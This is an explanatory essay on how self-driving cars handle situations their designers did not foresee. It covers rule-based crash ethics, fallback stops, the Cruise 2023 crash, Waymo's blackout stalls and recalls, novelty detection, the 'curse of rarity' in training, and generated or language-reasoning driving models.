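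H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), traced the difficulty partly to language. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to a car, but it may or may not apply to a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty in borderline cases open texture. He thought lawmakers could not remove it, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they would want in the ones they missed.

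Leaving out cases can also hide conflicts between moral rules. For example, one rule might protect vulnerable road users while another puts more of the risk on people who bring heavy, fast machines onto the road. A motorcyclist belongs to both groups. More driving data would not resolve the conflict, because designers who wrote the two rules with pedestrians and lorries in mind may never have decided which aim matters more. A court can leave that question open until a case comes up, but software has to respond in some way the first time it encounters a motorcyclist.

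Aristotle had described the general problem, and a remedy, in the *Nicomachean Ethics* more than 2,000 years earlier. Laws have to speak in general terms, and in some matters no general statement is right every time. He blamed the subject matter for this, not the lawmaker. His remedy was equity, which means correcting the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have if present. He compared it to the flexible lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

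Equity needs someone present who understands the rule's purpose and has the authority to depart from it. A human driver can do this if there is time to think, but nobody can in a driverless car with one second left. The correction comes later, in a software update that helps only the next person. The German commission accepted something like this when it recommended an independent public agency to learn from such crashes. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner is a little like the lead ruler because its choice adapts to every speed, mass and position it measures, but it cannot adapt to the misleading signs that sent the runners onto the road.

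### When a simple rule is still better

Supporters of simple rules can accept all this and still argue that calculating harm is worse, because a calculation is only as good as its estimates. Suppose braking still has an expected harm of 10 in the parked-van example, and the chance of a cyclist is 0.5% in half of such emergencies and 3% in the other half. Swerving then has an expected harm of about 6 in the first half and 31 in the second. Software that always chose correctly would average 8, against 10 for a car that always braked. Software that always chose wrongly would average about 20.5. The calculation therefore does better than the simple rule only if it is wrong less than 16% of the time.

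That standard is hard to meet when the car has half a second and the possible victim is out of sight, but much easier when the car is following a group of cyclists on a clear day and has half a minute to decide whether to overtake. The argument from poor estimates therefore supports braking by default in sudden emergencies and risk-weighted planning for most of the driving before them.

Gerdes also values predictability. People who keep to the rules of the road would know that the car will not swerve into them to save someone else. This helps them only if they have time to act on it, as a cyclist does when planning around a car that always waits behind. It does not help a pedestrian who is half a second from being hit. Predictability can also invite abuse. Geisslinger and colleagues mention that pedestrians might step out in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop.

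The stronger part of the defence is that written rules can be inspected. Goodall worried that a manufacturer could make its cars protect their own passengers at other people's expense and hide this preference in a neural network, where only years of crash statistics would reveal it. An inspector could find the same preference in a written rule before the first car was sold. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires manufacturers to give German authorities access to software and algorithms on request.

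But if a trained network decides when a rule applies, an inspector would have to test the network as well as read the code. "Brake for pedestrians" is a clear instruction, but the car would not apply it to a wheelchair user whom the network classes as an object. The tests would therefore have to include wheelchair users.

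## What the vehicle does when no rule fits

Goodall expected any set of moral rules to miss some scenarios, so his 2014 proposal for crash ethics included an instruction for those cases. The proposal has three phases, each building on the one before as the technology improves.

In the first phase, developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists agree on a public set of rules, such as preferring injury to death. If the rules favour neither of two options, perhaps because both would cause similar injuries, the car compares them on a numerical safety scale. Goodall wanted this scale to be independent of insurance figures and suggested starting from the values of life used in medicine, for example to choose who receives an organ transplant. If no rule covers the case, the rules conflict or the right action is uncertain, the car should "brake and evade".

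The second phase uses machine learning for cases the rules don't cover. People score possible actions in simulated and recorded crashes as more or less ethical, taking as long as they need, and a neural network learns from the scores. A network that only copied drivers would learn what people do, which may differ from what they think is right. A driver might push another car into oncoming traffic to save himself. The rules from the first phase still limit the network, because it could learn something nobody intended from a narrow set of training examples.

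In the third phase, the car explains its decisions in ordinary language. Goodall wanted this because engineers who do not know why a car behaved badly cannot make sure that it won't do so again. He pointed to research on extracting readable rules from trained networks, although he accepted that some decisions would not reduce to a rule and that some rules would be too complicated to help.

Waymo's cars now resemble Goodall's second phase, but with a larger role for the networks. Goodall's network fills the gaps between the rules, while Waymo's networks propose nearly all of the driving and a checking layer rejects some of it. For the third phase, a language model can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything a car does, but the explanation may not match the calculation that controlled the car.

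"Brake and evade" is also incomplete. A moving car can nearly always brake, but it can evade only if it has somewhere to go, and the instruction doesn't cover cases where an escape route leads towards somebody else. It was meant for the last seconds before a crash, but many of the unlisted cases a robotaxi encounters are slow ones, such as a blocked street. And it takes effect only if the software detects that no rule fits.

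### From an unfamiliar scene to a stop

Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a street where firefighters have laid hoses across both lanes, and its designers never considered hoses. A fallback would typically begin when the software detects something unusual in the scene. The taxi then slows. A gentle stop takes about 21 metres from 40 km/h but only 3 metres from 15 km/h, and the lower speed gives the sensors more time to scan the road.

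Next, the taxi sends a question to a remote operator. Waymo's "fleet response" agents answer such questions, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An agent looking at the camera images might confirm that the street is closed and suggest turning round. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises the possibility that the car's software will reject every suggestion, in which case the operator cannot help.

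If the taxi still cannot continue, it brings itself to a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the engineering standard SAE J3016 defines this only as a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest available.

Where a car stops can depend on how much of it still works. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, described the five "degraded states" it used.

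| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving functions | Slows gradually to a stop, steering clear of places such as junctions |
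| 5 | Total loss of the main driving functions | Stops quickly in its lane |

This scheme responds to malfunctions. If every part works but the software's model of the street is wrong, the car enters none of the five states. It therefore needs a separate detector for unfamiliar scenes.

### Detecting the unfamiliar

One method measures how far a scene lies from the training data. The software describes each object by a set of numbers $z_i$ and compares them with the average $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the training examples. If the numbers vary independently, the distance is

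$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

Suppose the pedestrians in the data are on average 0.5 metres wide, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and walk at 1.4 metres per second. Someone pushing a 1.7-metre-long bicycle at that speed has a distance of 12, far outside the usual range. But the method can detect only differences in the measured quantities. The cardboard box with a child inside, from the earlier example, looks like thousands of empty boxes, so its distance is close to zero.

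Engineers can also train several networks separately and measure how much their estimates differ. Suppose five networks estimate the chance that a pedestrian will step out at 5%, 10%, 50%, 80% and 90%, an average of 47%. Estimates this far apart suggest that the training data were not enough to determine the answer, whereas five estimates of 47% would mean only that the pedestrian was hard to predict. This method can miss errors, because networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer.

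The simplest method for detecting an unfamiliar object uses the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class it rates most likely. The probabilities usually have to add up to 100% across the classes that the designers listed, so an object that belongs to none of them can still receive a high score. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed this in 2017 by feeding random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, which classified the noise as a digit with about 91% confidence. They also found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so it is a useful warning sign but can't guarantee that an object is familiar.

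A record of changes over time can also help. Uber's software in Tempe, for instance, repeatedly reclassified Elaine Herzberg. It could have treated those changes as a sign that she fitted none of its classes, and slowed down.

### False alarms and misses

All these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the car reacts. For example, a detector's scores might follow a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar scenes and on 3 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The car in this example checks one scene a second for ten hours a day.

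| Threshold | Unfamiliar scenes missed | False alarms per car per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16% | 819 |
| 3 | 50% | 49 |
| 4 | 84% | 1 |

No company could run a taxi service with 819 false alarms per car per day, or even 49. Waymo's cars in California get remote help about once every 200 miles, which is about once a day for a car that averages 20 mph over ten hours. To keep false alarms that low, this imaginary detector would have to miss most unfamiliar scenes. A better detector, whose scores for unfamiliar scenes centred on 6, would miss only about 2% of them at the same threshold of 4. Progress therefore depends mainly on separating the two curves, because moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

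The help rate measures only part of a real detector's performance. Every request for help leaves a record, so staff can check whether the car needed help. If a car drives on when it should have requested help, there is no request to check, and the company may learn of the miss only from a complaint, a crash or a search of its driving records.

Missed detections also limit how much the rest of the fallback can help. Suppose a detector misses 20% of unfamiliar scenes and the fallback works in 99% of the scenes the detector catches. The fallback then resolves about 79% of all unfamiliar scenes. Making the fallback work every time would raise this to 80%, while halving the misses would raise it to about 89%. Ordinary driving will be good enough in some of the missed scenes. In the others, slower speeds, remote operators and safe stopping places don't help, because the software has mistaken a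 rare case for a common one and never triggers them.

Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026 show the consequences. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the company's cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get round Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrections, but the cars kept entering construction zones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company said that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The cars drove on when they should have kept out, either because the software did not register the closures or because it registered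 them and continued anyway.

Waymo recalled its software on 20 November. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, attributes the recall to closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, including those where a police officer directs traffic. An officer waving cars through a red light is familiar to human drivers, but it still caused trouble for the largest American fleet after more than 200 million driverless miles.

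### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at 35 km/h and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car, which had nobody aboard, hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

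The second movement was the fallback. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, how hard and on which side. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact with a person, but for a side impact it pulled the car over.

The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise filed with the commission, found that the software had wrongly recorded a side impact. The software located the impact from the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before. The woman was lying face down in front of the car, but the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The map also had the edge of the outermost lane wrong. The car was already in that lane, where a pullover would have ended, but because of the error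 the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

As a precaution, Cruise's designers had programmed the software to treat any unidentified object as a possible person after a collision, so its failure to keep classifying the woman as a pedestrian did not affect the choice of response. But that choice still depended on where she was, and the design relied on the tracking being right when it was least reliable.

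A case the designers left out had contributed to the crash earlier. About five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, it predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but its software did not consider collisions between other road users. Koopman quotes Cruise staff calling it an "insane hypothetical" to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. They were applying a likelihood cut-off without giving it a number. Koopman replies that developers' opinions of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

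The car stopped again because the woman's body made one of its wheels slip. The software registered the slip as a fault, entered a degraded state and slowed the car to a halt. Otherwise the car might have dragged her as far as 30 metres. The car never detected that someone was underneath. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then.

Koopman recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for remote help before it moves. He suggests that Cruise might have designed its cars differently because the company had faced intense criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic.

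Cruise stopped its driverless service and recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the updated version would have stayed still after the impact, and estimates that the old version could have caused another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over 5 million miles, so on its own estimate the chance of at least one such collision by then was about 5% to 39%. In a fleet that drives 33 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's now does in California, the same rate would mean between one every nine months and about one a month. The update was never tested for long on public roads. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed the federal investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

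### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Two years later, Waymo's fleet had the opposite problem in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's designers had a rule that the cars should treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases the car would first request confirmation from a remote operator that it could go, and wait at the junction until somebody answered.

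Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's later filing with the Public Utilities Commission (2026), some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above usual and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot.

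Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff had to collect it after the rest. The count includes stops caused by congestion or erratic drivers, not only those at dark signals.

The design assumed that an operator would usually answer promptly, which is reasonable when cars run into difficulty at different times. At one request per 200 miles, 829 cars averaging 10 mph would produce about 41 requests an hour. Five operators who needed two minutes for each could answer 150. But if every car asks once in the same hour, 679 requests are still waiting at the end of it, and the last car in the queue will wait another four and a half hours. (The staffing figures are invented, but any fixed team has such a limit.)

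This danger doesn't show up in averages. Suppose each of the 829 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance on any day of needing help at a dark signal. If the cars' troubles are unrelated, the company can expect about one request a day. If they all come from city-wide power cuts, it can expect no requests on 999 days out of 1,000 and 829 on the remaining day. Only the second pattern would overwhelm the operators, but a likelihood cut-off based on frequency per mile would treat the two alike because their averages are the same.

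Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. This figure does not include delays to emergency vehicles stuck behind stationary taxis. At a city hearing in March, officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck in this way (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Waymo had at first declined to say how many cars had stalled, and its representative cited trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

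The company made two main changes. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. Staff can also mark a whole area as having lost power, so the cars have enough context to cross more junctions without asking. These are sensible fixes for a power cut because they reduce the number of questions instead of relying on more people to answer them. They may do less in a flood or an earthquake, when cars could have different questions and no connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December power cut also knocked out mobile networks.

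Koopman, quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, called the episode an "operational management failure". Smith and Matt Wansley had already urged emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. Smith also noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, somebody may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

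### When stopping is the wrong default

Stopping is a good default when traffic can get round the car and nobody needs the space it occupies, but a bad one on a railway crossing, in front of a fire station or in a tunnel filling with smoke. A stationary car in a fast motorway lane is a hazard. One stopped taxi on a narrow road could trap everyone behind it during a wildfire.

But a car following a general instruction to clear the road would also have dragged the woman in San Francisco, as Cruise's car did. The right choice depends on how the harm of waiting compares with the harm of moving by mistake. Suppose that dragging someone is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for the ten seconds an operator needs to look at the video. The car should then wait whenever the chance that somebody is underneath is above one in 100,000. After a collision with something the car cannot identify, that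 chance is far higher.

At a dark traffic light, waiting a few seconds delays traffic only slightly and may prevent a crash. After several minutes, the car is holding up buses and perhaps an ambulance, while the operator's answer is no more useful than it was at the start. A time limit on the fallback would make sense, after which a car at a junction with good visibility would cross slowly under the four-way-stop rule. A car that may have hit someone should stay still until a person has checked, however long that takes.

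### What regulations require of a fallback

If the driver does not take over when a lane-keeping system prompts them to, UN Regulation 157 requires the system to perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre" that minimises the danger to people in the vehicle and other road users. The regulation also requires that a vehicle in a detectable collision "shall be brought to a standstill". It did not apply to Cruise's car in California, and the standstill requirement alone might not have helped, because the car did stop before it moved again.

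The newer UN Regulation 185, for vehicles that may have no driver, was still open to objections from national governments in December 2026. Its drafters changed the fallback requirements shortly before the vote in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records another change, which replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The new name is more accurate, since the risk was never guaranteed to be minimal, but it also sets a lower standard. Smith regretted the prospect of such a change. For four years he has argued that a "minimal risk condition" should have to meet a minimum standard, which a car would fail if it simply paused in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not.

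In April 2026, SAE's *ADS* (2026) noted that the draft would require manufacturers to report a vehicle that failed to reach the required condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. Under that wording, a taxi that stopped in the middle of a junction could count as a success.

California's Public Utilities Commission uses a simpler measure. It counts any stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, wherever the car is. This includes taxis waiting at dark traffic lights, but not the cars that drove into the closed lanes on Route 101.

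## Learned behaviour in situations nobody programmed

A fallback starts only if the software detects a problem. Otherwise the learned policy keeps driving, even through a scene unlike anything in its training data. Unlike a written rule, which applies only when its condition holds, a trained network turns any set of sensor readings into a path through a long series of multiplications and additions. It will therefore propose a path for a street full of fire hoses as well as for an empty one.

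### What a network does with a new object

A learner far simpler than a neural network can show where such an output comes from. Suppose a program stores a few objects that good drivers met on the road, along with how hard they braked for each. For a new object $x$, it averages the stored responses $a_i$, giving more weight to objects with a higher similarity $s_i(x)$:

$$a(x) = \frac{\sum_i s_i(x)\,a_i}{\sum_i s_i(x)}$$

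The drivers did not brake for a plastic bag, braked at 2 metres per second squared for a cardboard box, and braked at 6 for a tyre. Now a mattress lies 30 metres ahead, and its similarities to the bag, the box and the tyre are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The program averages the drivers' braking, weighted by these similarities, and brakes at 2.8. At 60 km/h the car would have to brake at 4.6 to stop in time, so it hits the mattress.

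If the new object resembled nothing in the data, the similarities might be 0.002, 0.005 and 0.003. The answer would still be 2.8, because dividing by the total cancels the change in scale. The output therefore doesn't show that the evidence is a hundred times weaker.

Averaging can also fail when there are two good responses. If half the drivers in the data steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the average of their paths goes straight into it. Planners therefore often produce several candidate paths with a probability for each.

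A neural network is much better than this program because it learns its own measure of similarity. It may learn that an object's size and hardness matter and its colour doesn't. But it can also learn the wrong thing. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that has seen only red apples and calls a green one a pear. If the pedestrians in a car's training data always use crossings, the network may rely on the crossing to recognise a pedestrian.

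The word "interpolation", which people often use for how a network handles new scenes, is slightly misleading because it implies that the network fills in between known examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that when data have as many dimensions as an image, a new example almost never lies between the old ones in the strict sense. Whether the network works in a new scene depends on whether the features it has learned still matter there, and the amount of data alone does not determine that.

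Good drivers seldom get into trouble, so a network trained to copy them is given few examples of how to get out of it. The Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale reported in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) that imitation alone was not enough, even with 30 million examples. They added artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course, including some that ended in collisions, and penalised the network for bad outcomes.

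### Learning as the backup and learning as the driver

In the second phase of Goodall's proposal, a network handles only the cases that the rules leave open. This has the advantage that rules chosen by people cover everything foreseeable, but it uses the network only where examples are scarcest. If the rules cover all but one scene in 100,000, engineers will have very little evidence of how well the network handles the rest.

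In Waymo's cars, a trained network proposes each path and a separate layer checks it. The network's general driving skill can help in an unfamiliar scene, but the checking layer can reject only paths that break its set limits. For example, a limit on collisions with people would not stop a car from driving over a fire hose.

Waymo (2026) calls this independent check "non-negotiable". How much it helps depends on whether it fails in the same scenes as the network. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous path in 10% of unfamiliar scenes and the check misses 10% of dangerous paths. If the two errors are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through in 1% of these scenes. But if half of the dangerous paths result from a detection error that also affects the check, such as mistaking a child in a box for an empty box, the figure rises to 5.5%.

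Tesla and the British company Wayve give the network a larger role by building end-to-end systems. Nvidia, which supplies driving software for Mercedes-Benz cars, runs an end-to-end network alongside separate conventional safety software, so its design is closer to Waymo's. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that competitors were increasingly relying on single end-to-end systems. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues had already found in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) that end-to-end learning was becoming the predominant approach to planning.

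In 2026, a trained network responds first to unlisted cases in all of these companies' cars, and none of the companies uses learning mainly as a backup. The designs differ in what can overrule the network.

### The curse of rarity

Training adjusts the numbers inside a network, called parameters, in small steps. After each batch of examples, the computer calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the network's score, then moves the parameters in the direction that improves the score fastest. This direction is called the gradient. Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) analyses what happens to the gradient when the examples that matter are very rare.

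Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters, $X$ for a driving example drawn from the distribution $P$, and $f_\theta(X)$ for the network's score on it. Training aims to maximise the expected score, so it needs the gradient

$$\mu = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_P[f_\theta(X)]$$

No computer can average over all possible driving, so it estimates the gradient from $n$ examples:

$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i, \qquad Y_i = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(X_i)$$

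The estimate is right on average, but any one batch gives a noisy version of it.

Liu and Feng then split the examples into normal events, $A$, and critical events, $B$, which make up a share $\rho$ of the total. They suppose that normal events contribute nothing to the gradient on average, because their effects cancel out:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\,Y \cdot \mathbb{I}_A(X)\,] = 0$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}_A$ is 1 for a normal event and 0 for a critical one, and $\mathbb{I}_B$ is the reverse. A second estimate can therefore ignore the normal events:

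$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i \cdot \mathbb{I}_B(X_i)$$

Both estimates have the correct average, $\mu$. The theorem says that, for each parameter, the ordinary estimate is much noisier:

$$\text{Var}(\tilde{\mu}) \geq \frac{1}{\rho}\,\text{Var}(\hat{\mu})$$

The proof is short. It relies on an independence assumption, which is that the squared gradient is no larger or smaller on average in critical events than in normal ones. For a single parameter, this means that $\mathbb{E}[Y^2\,\mathbb{I}_B] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$. Then

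$$\text{Var}(Y\,\mathbb{I}_B) = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2 \leq \rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \rho\mu^2 = \rho\,\text{Var}(Y)$$

where the middle step holds because $\rho$ is at most 1. Dividing both sides by $n$ and by $\rho$ gives the theorem.

An earlier draft, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), uses one in a million as an example of $\rho$. The ordinary estimate then has at least a million times the variance. Because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of examples, the ordinary estimate needs about a million times as many examples to reach the same precision.

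Suppose each normal scene pushes a parameter up or down by 1 with equal probability, and each critical scene pushes it up by 1. If one scene in a million is critical, a million scenes contain one useful push on average. The pushes from the normal scenes mostly cancel, but they typically leave noise of about 1,000 in one direction or the other. The table shows how many scenes are needed in this example to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the true gradient.

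| Share of critical scenes | Using all scenes | Ignoring normal scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 billion | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 100 trillion | 100 million |

The last column includes the normal scenes that the second estimate discards, and every row works out at about 100 critical scenes. Ignoring normal scenes removes the noise but does not make critical ones easier to find. When one scene in a million is critical, a fleet still has to drive through 100 million scenes to find about 100 critical ones.

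As a car gets safer, it becomes harder to train further, because it meets fewer critical events. Halving $\rho$ quadruples the number of scenes in the middle column. Koopman's heavy tail problem comes from having too many kinds of rare event, but Liu and Feng's problem arises even with only one kind, and they consider the shape of the tail inessential.

### How far the theorem applies

The independence assumption is most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random, as Liu and Feng point out, and the size of the gradient therefore has little to do with whether a scene is critical. Later the network has little to correct in normal scenes, but its errors in critical scenes may still be large. A factor of a million is therefore a poor guide to the whole of training. If each critical scene in the example pushed the parameter by 100 instead of 1, the ordinary estimate would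 have only about 100 times the variance of the other.

The condition on normal events fits the task Liu and Feng had studied before, teaching simulated drivers to endanger a self-driving car, because those drivers learn nothing about how to do that from an empty road. But a car that is learning to drive also has to learn lane-keeping, smooth braking and making progress, and it learns all of these from normal scenes. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold strictly in practice, and that the noise still grows sharply if normal events contribute only a little.

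Their analysis also does not settle which events are critical. The 2022 draft warns against counting only crashes as critical, because the network needs near misses to learn how crashes are avoided. Even a recording of a crash may begin with several uneventful seconds that belong with the normal events.

Liu and Feng report that, in object recognition, rebalancing the data usually copes with imbalances of less than 1,000 to 1, whereas the imbalance in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million to 1. Smaller networks may have additional difficulty with rare scenes. The student model in each of Waymo's cars, for example, could match its larger teacher very closely on average but lose some of the teacher's ability in those scenes.

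### Training on the critical events

Feng, Liu and colleagues applied the idea of the second estimate in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They removed the uncritical moments from simulated driving and joined up the critical ones, so that every step of training was informative. The network they trained controlled the surrounding traffic and learned when a cut-in or sudden braking would be most dangerous. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks, with the simulated traffic fed into its software. In these tests, the method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have. It found failures faster but did not teach the car to avoid them.

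Choosing the right scenes also helps in training the driver itself, but by far less than a factor of a million. Bronstein and colleagues at Waymo, in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), found that a planner trained on a tenth of their data did as well as one trained on all of it. When they favoured scenes that a separate model rated as difficult, again using a tenth of the data, the planner had 15% fewer collisions in simulation than one trained on everything.

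When simulations overrepresent danger, engineers can correct for it by weighting the results. If one in 100,000 ordinary cut-ins leads to a crash, but one in ten simulated cut-ins does, engineers should count each simulated crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash when estimating the real rate.

Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, used such weights to estimate the probability of dangerous cut-ins. Plain simulation would need more than 10 million runs to estimate a one-in-1,000 probability to within 1%. They modelled human drivers as caring imperfectly about the gap, the time to collision and their own speed, and searched eight driving styles for those most likely to cause a crash. Their method was roughly 10,000 times faster than plain simulation and 33% faster than a standard method of searching for rare events.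 But a cut-in involves only two vehicles and a few numbers, and Liu and Feng note that weighting can become very inefficient in complex scenes, where a few runs with very large weights may dominate the result.

### Generated scenes and collected scenes

A world model is a network that predicts what a vehicle's sensors would record next from what they have just recorded and what the vehicle does. Running it step by step produces a scene that responds to the car, so engineers can simulate events their fleet has never encountered. Waymo's version builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very wide range of video. Its demonstrations in early 2026 included an elephant in the road and a flooded suburban street.

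This could remove the remaining obstacle in the table, the need for 100 million scenes to find 100 critical ones. But the generated scenes have to be accurate in the ways that affect driving. For example, a generated elephant might look realistic but move like a cow. Engineers also still have to request unusual scenes, such as one with an elephant. Waymo's announcement showed what the simulator could produce but gave no figure for how much training on such scenes reduces crashes.

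In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because, according to NHTSA, its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim remedy, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April. The recall shows that a company can be able to simulate a hazard without having taught its fleet to handle it. It does not show that world models fail, because the cars may not yet have trained on the simulated floods.

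Waymo has also published *WOD-E2E* (2025), a collection of 4,021 segments recorded in real driving, about 12 hours in all, showing situations that occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. If that share refers to driving time, finding as many would take at least 40,000 hours of ordinary recordings. Human raters scored several possible paths in each test scene from 0 to 10, and a model's score depends on how well its path matches the rated ones. This avoids penalising a model for taking a sensible path that differs from the recorded driver's.

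*Poutine* (Rowe and colleagues, 2025), a model with 3 billion parameters that handles images, words and paths, won Waymo's 2025 competition on this dataset. It trained on 83 hours of ordinary driving and 11 hours of Waymo's rare events, then on fewer than 500 scenes that people had rated. It scored 7.99 on the test scenes. An earlier stage of the model scored 8.12 on a different set, close to the score for the path the human driver took.

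This is impressive for so little data, but the model only proposed paths for recordings. It never controlled a car, either in simulation or on the road, so its errors could not build up as the imitating network's did in 2018.

### Models that reason in words

Liu and Feng observe that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training. Learners are probably helped by already knowing a great deal about the world. Models trained on text and images have some of this knowledge, and researchers hope that putting a scene into words will help the models apply it. A network that has never trained on scenes of fire hoses in a street may still have trained on text stating that vehicles should not drive over them.

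In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke presents EMMA, a Waymo research model built on Gemini. It takes images, a command such as "turn left" and a text record of the car's recent motion, and produces the points the car should pass through next. When Waymo introduced EMMA in 2024, it reported that having the model write out its reasoning first improved its planning by 6.7% in tests on recorded driving.

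Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model trained to explain which features of a scene matter and then plan a path. In difficult cases, its plans were up to 12% more accurate than those of a version that produced only a path, and it had fewer close encounters with other road users in simulation. Nvidia also ran the model in a car on city streets, where it responded in 99 milliseconds, which was fast enough for driving. A car at 40 km/h travels about 1.1 metres in that time. The evidence that reasoning improved the model's handling of rare cases came from recordings and simulation, not from the road test.

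The explanations need checking as well, because a model could write that it will stop for a hose and then produce a path that crosses it. Nvidia's researchers gave their model extra training to make its actions agree with its stated reasons, which improved agreement by 37%.

### Waymo and the school buses

Traffic laws in the United States generally require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it drove past the front of the bus near students getting off, turned left around it and then passed the stop arm on the other side. The regulator opened an investigation on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives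 around a stopped school bus* (2025).

Waymo gave its explanation of a wider pattern in a filing that December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025). Its cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August the company had released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With this method, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

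The filing does not specify whether the new method was a trained network, although Waymo's published design uses one for prediction. The designers had considered school buses, but a change in one part of the software brought two sensible aims they had given the car into conflict. School buses are also common, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation.

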